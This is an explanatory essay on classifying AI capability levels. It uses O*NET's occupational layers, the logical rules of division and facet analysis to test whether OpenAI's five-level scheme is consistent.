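# Taxonomies of AI capability levels: classifying skills and occupational roles consistently

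## What are skills, tasks, occupations and capability levels?

A taxonomy of AI capability classifies artificial intelligence systems by what they can do. Many arrange their categories as levels, each more advanced than the one below. AI developers use these taxonomies to describe progress, economists to estimate which work AI could affect, and governments to monitor AI. Their vocabulary comes from psychology, labour economics and personnel management, and words such as "skill" and "task" mean different things in each field.

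One widely quoted scheme, from OpenAI, has five levels: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. These words name different kinds of things. A chatbot is a software product with a conversational interface. "Reasoner" refers to a mental ability, and "agent" to a way of operating, in which a system takes many steps towards a goal by itself. An innovator is someone who plays a certain part in a firm or a science, and an organization is a social body with a division of labour. To judge whether a list like this is consistent, one needs separate terms for the worker's capacities, the work, and the position in which someone does it.

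### Abilities, skills, tasks and occupations

A task is a piece of work with a goal and a result that someone can judge, such as computing the fee on a purchase order. Labour economists use the word similarly, for a unit of work activity that produces output. They use "skill" to mean a worker's whole stock of capabilities for performing tasks. Psychologists distinguish a cognitive ability, which is a capacity that many different tasks draw on, such as reasoning or memory, from a skill, which is a learned proficiency in one kind of activity, such as programming or negotiating. Many authors call cognitive abilities "cognitive skills", so readers have to check whether a given list contains abilities or skills.

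The Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a database of occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor, is the fullest public attempt to keep these terms apart. *The Content Model* (2010), from a National Research Council review of the database, describes an ability as an attribute that reflects a person's capability for a particular category of tasks and stays fairly stable over much of a lifetime. O*NET's *Content Model Reference* now describes abilities as "natural talents and capabilities". Canada's equivalent, Employment and Social Development Canada's *Personal Abilities and Attributes*, covers "innate and developed aptitudes" that help people acquire knowledge and skills. An AI system has no natural talents or lifespan in this sense, but the idea of a capacity that serves many tasks still applies to it.

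Skill was harder to define. The National Research Council found that the developers of the O*NET prototype had not clearly defined the term, although their reports did contain a usable distinction, that skills depend on experience and practice and make sense only in relation to some domain of knowledge. The Council warned that users could easily confuse entries in the skills list with similarly named entries elsewhere. They are still easy to confuse in the current O*NET database, which lists reading comprehension as a skill and written comprehension as an ability.

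Tasks make up jobs, which in turn make up occupations. The Maldives Ministry of Finance, in a national classification that uses the International Labour Organization's wording, defines a job as a set of tasks and duties for one person, and an occupation as a set of jobs with highly similar main tasks and duties. An occupation is therefore a category of jobs rather than a position that one person holds. The National Research Council gives the example of commercial aircraft pilots, an occupation that includes many different jobs depending on the airline, the aircraft and the purpose of the flight.

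An occupational role is a position in a particular organization, with its tasks, authority and responsibilities. Two people in the same occupation can hold quite different roles. "Innovator" is ambiguous because it can mean such a role or anyone who has produced something new.

### The layers of O*NET

The O*NET database is based on a "content model", a fixed set of variables for describing any occupation. O*NET's *What's New* reports that this model was reorganized in May 2026 under three headings: worker, job and market. Abilities and skills describe the worker, while tasks and work activities describe the job. The database stores each of these in its own file and the links between them in further files.

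| Layer | Number of entries | Example from the billing clerk's profile |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | 52 | Number facility |
| Skills | 35 | Mathematics |
| General work activities | 41 | Processing information |
| Detailed work activities | 2,087 | Verify accuracy of financial or transactional data |
| Tasks | 18,838 | Verify accuracy of billing data and revise any errors |
| Occupations | 1,016 | Billing and posting clerks |

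Work activities fall between a worker's capacities and the tasks of one occupation. One activity can be part of many tasks. The National Research Council gives the example of throwing a ball, which many sporting tasks share. A task can also involve several activities, as when a baseball pitcher's task of throwing strikes includes both throwing the ball and processing information about the batter. The August 2026 release of O*NET has 24,087 links between its 18,838 tasks and the detailed activities, or about 1.3 per task, and another 381 links between abilities and work activities. No file links abilities directly to tasks, so finding out which abilities a task requires means going through the activities or making a separate judgement.

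The borders between the layers are not always clear. The Council asked why "repairing and maintaining mechanical equipment" should count as a general work activity and not as a task or a skill. The question still applies, because O*NET OnLine's *Browse by Transferable Skills* lists "repairing" as a skill, and one of a billing clerk's tasks is to fix equipment jams. The skill is a proficiency, the work activity is a type of behaviour common to many occupations, and the task is a piece of work in a particular office. But a reader cannot tell from the word "repair" alone which of these an author means, and the same is true of "reasoning" or "research" in a list of AI levels.

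Job analysts normally start from tasks. According to Dorsey and Oppler, researchers at the Human Resources Research Organization, an analyst first establishes what people in an occupation do, then infers the knowledge, skills and abilities they need, and builds tests of those. A test result is valid only to the extent that it supports conclusions about the work itself. Descriptions that stay close to the work represent it accurately, but many are needed. Dorsey and Oppler calculate that judging AI against a professional exam of 160 questions for each of about 1,000 occupations would take some 160,000 judgements, few of which would carry over from one occupation to another. Judgements about 52 abilities would apply much more widely but would be less informative about any single job.

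### A billing clerk's job

Billing and posting clerks record billing data and prepare invoices. The United States had about 430,000 of them in 2024. O*NET OnLine's *Billing and Posting Clerks* lists 28 tasks for them, and four are enough to show how the layers fit together. The profile lists skills and abilities for the occupation as a whole, so their pairings with particular tasks here are only illustrative.

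- To compute a charge, the clerk reads a purchase order or a hospital record and works out the amount due. The skills are reading comprehension and mathematics. The abilities include written comprehension, number facility and deductive reasoning, since the clerk applies a general price rule to a particular case.
- Checking billing data for errors calls on the skill of critical thinking and on an ability named problem sensitivity, which means noticing that something is wrong without necessarily solving it.
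- Resolving a discrepancy in the accounts draws on critical thinking again, but also on inductive reasoning, because the clerk has to combine scattered entries into one explanation.
- When contacting a customer about an account, the clerk uses the skills of speaking and active listening, and the abilities of oral comprehension and oral expression.

Weakness in one ability can cause failure at a task even when the other abilities it requires are sufficient. For example, someone who calculates quickly but cannot understand a hospital record will not work out the right charge. Success at one task also does not guarantee success at another, even when both involve reasoning.

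Some features of the job, such as the clerk's authority, appear in none of the four tasks. If a customer disputes a $40 late fee, working out whether the contract allows the fee is a task, but whether the clerk may waive it depends on what the firm permits. Two clerks at different firms could do identical tasks equally well, even if one may cancel small charges and the other must refer every dispute to a supervisor. The firms might also differ on who is responsible for a wrong invoice. Even the O*NET task of reviewing costs and revenues "to set rates" partly depends on authority, because anyone competent can work out a suitable rate but only someone with the firm's authorization can make it binding on customers.

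Authority of this kind comes from the employer. US federal law (*5 USC 5102*) defines a position as the work, "consisting of the duties and responsibilities, assignable to an employee". The Kansas Administrative Regulations' *Position* (1979) adds that an "appointing authority" assigns or delegates those duties. In the federal service, a written position description also covers supervisory relationships, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Position Management and Position Classification*. Testing a clerk's arithmetic could not reveal the clerk's assigned duties, who assigned them or who supervises whom, and testing an AI system could not reveal these things either.

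The O*NET database records a little of this under "work context", which it lists separately from tasks. Of the billing clerks who answered the survey, 55% reported "some freedom" to make decisions, and 37% said their decisions had important results for co-workers or the company. These figures describe the occupation as a whole and don't show what a given clerk may decide. The National Research Council pointed out that O*NET's developers had never established whether context varies more between workplaces than between occupations. The developers had also listed organizational variables, including roles and autonomy, but as of 2010 the programme collected no data on them. The Council saw no clear way to fit such data into the database, since they are not tied to occupations.

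### Capability, performance, autonomy and deployment

Capability is what an AI system can do under stated conditions, whether described in terms of abilities, skills or tasks. The conditions matter because the same model may calculate a firm's charges correctly with access to its price list and fail without the list.

A single performance is weak evidence of capability. A system that prices only 60% of orders correctly will probably get the first one right. Completing a series of tasks without error is harder. If a system has a 95% chance of handling each invoice correctly, and its errors are independent, it will complete a batch of 20 without a mistake only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A single failure is equally inconclusive, since the instructions may have been poor. For human workers, Dorsey and Oppler separate "can do" characteristics, such as knowledge and ability, from "will do"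 characteristics, such as motivation and personality, and a worker's results depend on both.

In *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly high-income countries, sets the rating on each of its AI capability scales at the highest level at which AI shows "robust and reliable performance". The rating describes the state of the art across AI systems, so a particular system may lack some of what the level includes.

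Autonomy is how much of a task a system carries out without human direction in a given deployment. A firm can have a model draft invoices for a clerk to approve, or let the same model send them unreviewed. The model's capability is the same in both cases, so some authors give autonomy a separate scale. Autonomy also differs from authority. A configuration error could let software send invoices unsupervised even though nobody at the firm gave it permission.

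Deployment is the actual use of a system. It depends on capability, cost, law and the preferences of employers and customers. The OECD therefore presents its indicators as a guide to where AI could technically perform key tasks, and does not predict whether AI will replace the people who do them.

### Taxonomies and ladders

A taxonomy in the strict sense sorts things into kinds. A ladder orders categories so that each level has more of something than the level below. O*NET's list of abilities is a taxonomy because number facility is neither higher nor lower than oral expression.

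The US civil service classifies jobs first by kind of work and then by level. Under the U.S. Code, an agency places each position in a class based on its duties, responsibilities and required qualifications. It then places each class in a grade based on the difficulty of the work, the level of responsibility and the qualifications required. These grades form the General Schedule pay scale, which runs from GS-01 to GS-15. An accounting post and a laboratory post can therefore be different kinds of work at the same grade, in which case moving from one to the other is not a promotion.

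A single skill can also have levels. For speaking, O*NET OnLine's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* places greeting tourists at 28, interviewing job applicants at 57 and arguing a case before the Supreme Court at 85. These levels can be ordered only because they all concern speaking. Each skill or ability has its own examples, so a 57 in speaking is not equivalent to a 57 in programming.

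Occupations can also be ranked by a chosen attribute. O*NET "job zones" rank them by the education, experience and training they require, and billing clerks fall in zone three, medium preparation. O*NET reports that in February 2026 it replaced its five zones with four and changed the assignments of 325 occupations. The number of levels in such a scheme and the boundaries between them are partly design choices. The OECD combines kinds and levels in its classification of AI, which has nine kinds of capability with five levels each.

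### Who uses these schemes

Labour economists mostly work with tasks. In the model that Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) review, production consists of tasks that firms assign either to workers with different skills or to capital, meaning machines and software. A new technology can make workers more productive at tasks they already do, improve capital's performance, shift tasks from labour to capital, or create new tasks. These changes affect wages and employment differently, and a single rating of how advanced the technology is would not distinguish between them.

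Researchers use the O*NET lists to classify large bodies of data in the same terms. In *Extracting ONET Features from the NLx Corpus to Build Public Use Aggregate*, Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025) coded the text of 155 million job advertisements to elements of the O*NET content model. They also note that the National Academies found O*NET's measurement of tasks "needs substantial work" and that O*NET is updated slowly. The August 2026 release, for example, added new data from workers and occupational experts for 208 of the 912 occupations that have such data. Anthropic has matched conversations with its Claude models to O*NET tasks to study how people use the models at work.

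Employers use the descriptions to write job profiles and plan training, and public bodies use them to grade posts and set pay. More recently, regulators have become interested in capability itself. The OECD designed its indicators so that policy makers could monitor AI, as the European Union's AI Act requires, without having to interpret technical test results. It chose abilities over tasks on the grounds that the economy contains thousands of distinct tasks, most of which need several abilities that AI may acquire at different times.

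## What rules must a sound classification follow?

Logic textbooks used to include a chapter on division, the splitting of a class into smaller classes. Frické, in *Logical division*, traces the method from Plato and Aristotle to modern library catalogues. The rules of division are still a good test of whether a list of categories is consistent. They work for AI systems, abilities, tasks or occupations, but whoever writes the list must first decide which of these it divides.

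Logicians used the word "division" for several operations. Logical division splits a class into subclasses, such as triangles into obtuse-angled, right-angled and acute-angled. Physical division splits one thing into its parts, such as a sword into hilt and blade. Metaphysical division separates a thing's attributes, as when we describe a human being as rational, sentient and warm-blooded. Sorting AI systems into text generators and image generators is logical division. Listing one system's abilities to reason, remember and see is metaphysical division. Reasoning and memory may be two kinds of cognitive ability, but they are not two kinds of AI system, since one system can have both.

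### The four rules of division

Frické takes four rules from a 1918 logic handbook by J. J. Toohey. The most important for AI is that each step of division should separate categories by a single attribute, called the basis or principle of division. Toohey's example of breaking this rule is dividing men into Americans, Englishmen, Irishmen, Frenchmen, Germans, mechanics and artists. The list mixes nationality with vocation, so a French artist belongs in two categories. A list of AI systems as "open-weight, proprietary and medical" has the same fault. The first two categories concern whether the developer lets others download the model, and the last concerns what the system is used for.

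A list that mixes criteria can look sound for a while. If a public register sorts AI systems into "consumer", "hospital" and "autonomous", and at first only the army runs autonomous systems, no system falls into two categories until a hospital buys an autonomous one. In geometry, a theorem can guarantee that the categories in a mixed list never overlap, but no such theorem exists for a list of technologies. For example, "scalene, isosceles and equiangular" mixes sides with angles, but its categories stay separate because an equiangular triangle always has three equal sides.

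The categories must also exclude one another. Dividing magazines into scientific, literary and mathematical breaks this rule, because mathematical magazines are scientific. Dividing AI systems into language, vision and translation systems breaks it too, because translation is a use of language. Removing "translation" is not enough, since many models handle both text and images. The categories "text only", "images only" and "both" would exclude one another.

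Together, the categories must cover the whole domain. A scheme that sorts AI systems into "text only", "images only" and "both" has no place for a system that composes music from recorded sound. Adding an "everything else" category guarantees coverage, but readers learn almost nothing about what belongs in it. The opposite fault is a category with no members, which Aristotle did not allow. AI capability ladders often have empty categories by design, because their top levels describe systems that nobody has built. Such a level may be useful for planning, but it is a forecast, and its author has no cases to check the definition against.

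Finally, a division should not skip layers. In the list "verbal ability, spatial ability and adding fractions", the last entry belongs under numerical ability, which the list omits. Averaging a system's scores on the three entries gives fractions as much weight as all of verbal ability. Intermediate layers also store information. If all magazines are periodicals, a librarian who files a title under magazines does not need to record separately that it is a periodical.

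### Category mistakes

A list can also fail because its entries are of different logical types. Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, called this error a category mistake. In his best-known example, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is. The visitor has mistaken the university for another such institution, when it is the way these institutions fit together. Similarly, a newcomer to cricket might watch the bowlers and batsmen and ask which player supplies the team spirit. Team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players do their jobs, not a separate job.

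For Ryle, a concept's logical category is the set of ways one can legitimately use it. The list "reasoning, coding, lawyer" mixes categories if it is presented as three parallel kinds of AI capability, because reasoning is an ability, coding is a skill and "lawyer" is an occupation. For example, one can set aside an hour for coding but not for lawyer, and ask when a lawyer qualified but not when reasoning did.

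Ryle points out that a solicitor is never found "solicitoring", only drafting a will, defending a client or witnessing a signature. To find out whether a system can do a solicitor's work, one has to look at such tasks, many of which require reasoning. A list that includes both "reasoning" and "lawyer" therefore counts some of the same capability twice. In the book's first chapter, *Descartes' myth*, Ryle compares this kind of error to a shopper who claims to have bought a left-hand glove, a right-hand glove and a pair of gloves. The comparison is not exact, because a lawyer also has a licence and duties to clients. These do not follow from competence at the tasks, which is another reason to keep "lawyer" out of a list of abilities.

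A diagnosis of "category mistake" should not rest on the label alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*, philosophers have no satisfactory definition of the term, and the modern debate is mostly about why sentences such as "The number two is blue" sound wrong. Ryle thought them meaningless, a view W. V. Quine called "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". "This system can reason, write code and do a lawyer's work" is an ordinary sentence that may well be true. But treating the three entries as alternatives, counting them or putting them in order breaks the rule of one principle, whichever theory of meaning is right, because no single attribute separates them.

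### Facets

Often several attributes matter and none can be dropped. The standard remedy is to classify each object separately on each attribute, or facet. In Frické's example, a jeweller sorts the same rings once by price and again by gemstone. Three facets with four, three and three categories need ten terms but can describe 36 combinations.

The Indian librarian S. R. Ranganathan developed facet analysis for books in the 1930s. Hjørland explains in *Facet analysis* that older library schemes tried to list every subject in advance. Ranganathan wanted librarians to build subjects from parts instead. To describe a book on the history of mathematics in one country, a librarian would combine terms from separate lists of subjects, countries and periods. Ranganathan thought five facets were enough for all documents: personality (roughly, the main subject), matter, energy, space and time. Brian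 Vickery, who continued this work in Britain, required the terms in each facet to be mutually exclusive and to come from a single characteristic of division. The classical rules therefore apply within each facet, but categories from different facets may overlap.

Facets can fix "reasoning, coding, lawyer" if the thing being classified is a task. For example, a task might be to write a script that finds every contract in an archive that lacks a termination clause. Its main skill is programming and the occupation that needs the result is lawyer, so both labels can apply, each in its own facet. But the task requires both written comprehension and reasoning, so a single "ability" facet would have to hold two values at once. Each ability therefore needs its own facet, which records whether the task requires it or how much. An AI system can be described in the same way by a capability profile,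 which gives a separate level for each ability.

Hjørland makes two criticisms of facet analysis that apply to AI. First, the method assumes that its building blocks keep their meaning in every combination, but modern theories of meaning cast doubt on this. "Works without supervision" means something different for a spelling checker than for a surgical robot. Second, logic cannot supply the facets. Vickery ended up with 13 fundamental categories, while Ranganathan had five. The formula H₂O combines symbols for elements, but chemists had to discover what water consists of, and people once considered water itself an element. The choice of facets for AI likewise depends on evidence about AI systems.

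Social scientists have different names for different ways of combining principles of division. The University of Copenhagen's *Typology* quotes Alberto Marradi's (1990) definitions, in which a classification scheme uses one principle, a typology applies several jointly, and a taxonomy applies several in succession. The order matters in a taxonomy. Dividing AI systems by autonomy and then by subject puts unsupervised legal and medical systems next to each other, whereas the reverse order puts all legal systems together. The sociologist Kenneth Bailey instead uses "typology" for groupings derived from concepts and "taxonomy" for groupings derived from data. Few authors follow either usage strictly, so readers can infer little about how a scheme works from the word "taxonomy" in a title.

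Marradi also describes substruction, a procedure for inferring a list's principles from the descriptions of its types when the list's author never stated them. Suppose a vendor sells an "assistant" that helps with any subject under supervision, a "specialist" that helps with one subject under supervision, and an "autopilot" that handles one subject without supervision. The unstated principles are breadth and autonomy. Two values of each give four combinations, and the vendor's list omits the fourth, a system that handles any subject without supervision.

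### A procedure for building a taxonomy

The rules help find faults in a finished classification but give little help in making one. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, found 73 papers on information systems, computing and business that proposed new taxonomies. They judged that 24 relied on intuition alone, and they could not find a stated method in 30.

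Their definition fits facets better than trees. A taxonomy is a set of dimensions, each with at least two characteristics, and every object has exactly one characteristic in each dimension. The characteristics in a dimension must therefore be mutually exclusive and cover every object. Marradi would call this a typology.

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose a meta-characteristic, the broad feature from which all the others must follow. It depends on who will use the taxonomy and for what.
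2. Decide on the conditions for stopping.
3. Choose whether to begin with objects or with concepts. Plentiful data favour objects, and good knowledge of the field favours concepts.
4. Select a sample of objects, or propose dimensions and characteristics.
5. Look for characteristics that group the sampled objects, or look for objects that have the proposed characteristics.
6. Arrange the characteristics into dimensions, creating or revising the taxonomy.
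7. Check the stopping conditions. If any fails, return to step 3, where a change of approach is possible.

Nickerson and colleagues applied this method to mobile phone applications. Their meta-characteristic was how users interact with an application at a high level, which excluded technical matters such as network speed. They examined voice calls, messaging and mobile television, and derived two dimensions: whether the interaction is synchronous, and whether information flows one way or both ways. The method cannot end on a round that adds dimensions, so they went on to examine mobile advertising, navigation and other applications.

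The choice of meta-characteristic affects every later choice of characteristics. Someone who classifies computers by processing power will look at memory and processor speed, while someone who classifies them by how people use them will look at the interface. For AI, an economist who wants to know which work a system could do needs characteristics that describe task performance, and an official worried about misuse needs characteristics that describe possible harm. A list that serves both purposes is likely to mix principles of classification if its author doesn't state that it does so.

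Besides fitting the definition, a classification can be tested against eight objective stopping conditions. Two concern coverage and require that the researcher has examined all the objects or a representative sample, and that every characteristic has at least one object. Three concern stability and require that, in the last round, the researcher did not merge or split any objects, add any dimensions or characteristics, or merge or split existing ones. The last three rule out duplicate dimensions, duplicate characteristics within a dimension and duplicate combinations of characteristics. Researchers may choose which conditions to apply. A capability ladder whose top level no system has reached fails the requirement that every characteristic has an object, so its author would have to waive that requirement openly or remove the level.

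Five further conditions are matters of judgement. A taxonomy should be concise, robust enough to tell the objects apart, comprehensive, extendible, and explanatory rather than merely descriptive. For conciseness, Nickerson and colleagues suggest five to nine dimensions. The OECD's nine kinds of AI capability are at the top of that range, while a profile on all 52 O*NET abilities would far exceed it. Adding dimensions can make a taxonomy more robust but also makes it less concise, and the procedure has no formula for the trade-off.

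The method became popular, but many of the papers that followed did not fully explain how they built their taxonomies. Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2021), in *An Update for Taxonomy Designers*, counted 160 papers that built a taxonomy, of which 123 used the 2013 method. Only 85 of the 160 had a clear meta-characteristic, and only 77 were transparent about their stopping conditions.

### Natural kinds or useful categories?

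Nickerson and colleagues aim for useful taxonomies and think that a "correct" one cannot be defined. Many philosophers of science would object that some classifications follow real divisions in the world, called natural kinds, of which gold is the usual example. People create artificial kinds, such as magazines on science or literature, for a purpose.

John Stuart Mill argued in the 19th century that a scientific classification should form the groups about which one can make the most, and the most important, general statements. Hjørland's *Classification* quotes his complaint that grouping plants by their number of stamens and pistils is of little use, since such plants have little else in common. By Mill's test, sorting rocks into ten-gram classes is also a poor classification, though it is useful for calculating postage.

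The philosopher Richard Boyd treated many natural kinds as clusters of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. In a species, interbreeding and shared ancestry help keep the properties together. An individual can lack a few of them and still belong to the kind. Boyd was responding to the older idea that all members of a kind share an essential property, which fits living things poorly because members of a species often have some, but not all, of a long list of characteristics.

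On Boyd's view, "reasoning" would be a sound category of AI ability if performance on different reasoning tasks rose and fell together, and if something in the systems' training or internal workings explained why. A shared name and similar-looking test questions would not be enough. Researchers can test the first condition statistically. Categories of human ability might not be sound for AI, because whatever makes a group of abilities vary together in people may be absent from a machine.

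If categories need only serve a purpose, the demands are lighter, but the designer must still name the users and their purpose and show that the categories serve it. Different purposes can then justify different groupings. *Is an all-purpose classification possible?* (Gnoli, 2025) gives the example of rice and bamboo, which different disciplines group differently. Frické thinks logical division works best in purpose-made schemes, because the designer can choose categories that obey the rules. However, Nickerson and colleagues know of no sure test of a taxonomy's usefulness except watching whether people use it.

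The two views differ less in practice than in principle. If the purpose is to predict how a system will do on new tasks, the categories must support many general statements. Hjørland makes a similar point about the DSM, the American manual of mental disorders, whose third edition tended to put agreement between diagnosing doctors ahead of the validity of its categories. Agreement is fairly easy to achieve, as when people sort rocks by weight, but it does not make a diagnosis useful for predicting the effect of a treatment.

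The stricter standard, which requires a natural mechanism behind each category, suits cognitive abilities because people use ability scores to predict performance elsewhere. Employers and laws create occupational roles, so "billing clerk" can be a good category even if no natural mechanism links the clerk's tasks. But an employer's use for a term is not enough reason to conclude that it names an ability.

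### Fuzzy categories

Everyday categories often break the classical rules but are still useful. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that no characteristic is common to all games, which instead resemble one another as members of a family do. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed this into prototype theory, in which people judge whether something belongs to a category by how closely it resembles a typical example. A blackbird, for instance, is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. "AI agent" seems to be such a category. A system that plans and books a whole journey is clearly an agent, but a chatbot that runs one web search before it answers is a doubtful case.

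Frické, among others, rejects prototype theory and holds that grouping things by a single shared property is sound. But even if the theory is right about how people think, a published scheme should let two strangers place the same system in the same category. Elin Jacob, whom Hjørland quotes, separates categorization, which is flexible and varies with context, from classification, which has fixed classes so that people can refer to them reliably. An AI taxonomy can set a boundary, for instance by defining an agent as a system that takes at least ten actions without human input. The number is arbitrary, and some systems will fall just on either side of it. If many do, it is better to record the number of actions than to force the systems into two classes.

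Prototype theory explains why some birds are better examples of birds than others, and it would also allow for borderline cases of reasoning. It does not justify the list "reasoning, coding, lawyer", because it does not make an ability and an occupation kinds of the same thing.

### A logical checklist

A classification of AI capability can be checked against these requirements:

1. **Object:** The author states what the scheme classifies, such as systems, abilities, skills, tasks or occupational roles.
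2. **Purpose:** The author names the intended users and what they need the categories for.
3. **One principle:** A single attribute separates the categories at each step.
4. **Same type and layer:** No entry is a part, an attribute or a subdivision of another entry in the same list.
5. **Exclusivity:** Each object has only one place on each facet, with a stated rule for borderline cases.
6. **Coverage:** Every object in the domain has a place, and the author marks any category that is still empty.
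7. **Facets:** Attributes that can vary independently have separate facets.
8. **Grounds:** Ability categories support predictions about new tasks, while role categories match positions that organizations actually recognize.
9. **Order:** If the categories form a ladder, the author gives a separate reason for ranking them.

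## Do OpenAI's five levels classify one kind of thing?

OpenAI presented its five levels to employees at an all-hands meeting on 9 July 2024. Bloomberg reported them two days later, in an article that TechCentral republished. Much of the article's information came from a company spokesman, but Bloomberg also reproduced an OpenAI document with a one-line definition of each level. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* repeats those definitions. The public therefore received the definitions second hand and in two versions.

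| Level | OpenAI's document | Bloomberg's report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | AI with conversational language | AI that can interact with people in conversational language |
| 2. Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3. Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can spend several days taking actions for a user |
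| 4. Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can come up with new innovations |
| 5. Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same |

The versions differ in how much they require. A chatbot that recommends a glue to someone designing a chair has aided in invention but has not come up with an innovation. A program that sends one email has taken an action, but that is far less than several days of work.

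Senior leaders at OpenAI drew up the levels, regarded them as a work in progress, and planned to collect comments from employees, investors and the board. Bloomberg described the levels as a way to help people understand the company's thinking about safety and the future of AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive, later gave a different reason for them, saying the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) had become too overloaded to be useful.

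OpenAI had defined AGI as an autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that none of the five levels mentions AGI, so readers could not tell which level would count as AGI. This mattered commercially because Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. Willison (2026) reported in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the AGI clause appeared to end in April 2026.

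### How OpenAI has used the levels

At the July meeting, executives told employees that OpenAI was on level 1 and close to level 2. In September 2024 the company released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem before it answers. According to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024), Altman said that o1 took OpenAI to the beginning of level 2, and that level 2 "enables level three relatively quickly". About two weeks later, at a developer conference, he said OpenAI had "clearly got to level two" with o1. The video *OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'* includes his answer, in which he cites no test result and says only that the model can do impressive cognitive tasks.

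OpenAI later set some milestones that were job roles. In 2025 Altman announced two: an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Bellan, *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, 2025). In August 2026 the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that its unreleased Astra model was the intern-level research assistant (Latent Space, *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026*, 2026). OpenAI's safety framework also defines some thresholds by role.

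Altman told customers at a preview that Astra would probably be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters" (Axios, 2026). His description closely matches the definition of level 4, but he called this "AGI-like" and did not name a level. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about that time, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

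On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. It named perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for these thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Thresholds on a single quantity like this cannot mix abilities with roles, but an employer can learn little from a perplexity figure about what work a model can do.

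### The levels against the checklist

| Level | Attribute it names | Type of thing | Does it exclude its neighbours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Conversational language | Software product | No. A chatbot can also reason. |
| Reasoners | Quality of problem-solving | Cognitive ability, at a stated level | No. A reasoner can converse and take actions. |
| Agents | Taking actions, perhaps for days | Mode of operation | No. An agent can reason and invent. |
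| Innovators | Novelty of the result | Type of output, or an occupational role | No. An innovator can be an agent, or part of an organization. |
| Organizations | Amount and variety of work | Social body | No. An organization can consist of agents and innovators. |

OpenAI's list breaks the rule that a classification should use one principle, since each level names a different attribute. The levels are also unclear about whether they classify companies or models. In July 2024 OpenAI was on level 1, while in October Altman tied level 2 to a particular model. A company can offer a simple chatbot and an advanced agent at the same time, so a company's level is at best the level of its most advanced system.

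The five levels are also incomplete. An image generator that cannot hold a conversation doesn't fit any of them, even if professional illustrators use it. The levels also don't show how far a system exceeds human performance. Altman said in September 2026 that models were becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities, but the reported standard for reasoning goes no higher than that of a person with a doctorate.

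Level 2 has the most precise definition, but the reported definitions name no tests for deciding whether a model has reached a level. One possible test for level 2 is GPQA, a set of doctorate-level science questions. The video's author says that scholars at that level average about 60% on it, while The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering* gives a human-expert baseline of about 70%. A model that scored 65% would therefore pass by the first figure but not the second. The choice of test matters even more. The o1 preview scored only 7.7% on SciCode, a set of programming problems from scientific research, but the video's author thought that this test suited level 4 better than level 2.

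It is also unclear whether the "no tools" condition applies to the AI system or only to the person. Such conditions can change a result a great deal. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a system learns in unfamiliar puzzle environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with specialized software and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software, Live Science reports.

The overlaps between OpenAI's levels would not be a fault if the levels formed a cumulative scale, on which reaching a level implies having passed all lower levels. Schools, for example, assign each pupil to the highest year reached, so a pupil in the fifth year is classified only there despite having also completed the fourth. The consistency of OpenAI's levels therefore depends heavily on whether their order is right.

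### Manheim's critique

In July 2024, David Manheim, a researcher on AI policy, questioned both the categories and their order. Manheim argued that the five items are distinct applications of AI, paths it might take or outcomes it might have, rather than levels. Bloomberg had reported the scheme as a measure of progress towards human-level AI, but some of the items seemed to go beyond that. Manheim compared these items with three forms of superintelligence described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A machine that solves problems like a person with a doctorate, but much faster, would arguably have the first form, superior speed. An AI that makes innovations beyond human reach might have the second, superior quality of thought. An AI organization would resemble the third, in which many smaller intelligences achieve more together. OpenAI may have meant systems that only equal people and human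 organizations, but this is unclear from its short definitions.

Manheim also objected that OpenAI had given no grounds for the order of the levels. People without doctorates act independently every day, so acting does not require doctorate-level reasoning. Many grocery stores, taxi companies and factories employ nobody with a doctorate but still function as organizations. An AI system might therefore be an agent without being a reasoner, an innovator that cannot work independently for days, or an organization that cannot innovate. Manheim suspected that the levels served mainly to market the idea that OpenAI's progress was predictable.

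The human examples show that the order is not logically necessary, but they are weaker evidence about AI. A shop assistant without a doctorate has sight, common sense and years of practice in dealing with people, and a language model might need unusually strong reasoning to make up for lacking these. OpenAI could therefore be right that reasoning has to come before reliable action in language models, though this is an empirical question about actual systems.

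### Did later systems skip levels?

The best evidence against the order comes from innovators that are not agents. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model disproved a conjecture about the Erdős unit distance problem, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman wants to 'increase efforts on developing personal AGI'*. The problem dates from 1946 and concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The disproof was new to mathematics, which fits level 4, but it also answered a single problem, which is the work of a reasoner. The model did not have to book, buy or send anything on a user's behalf to find it.

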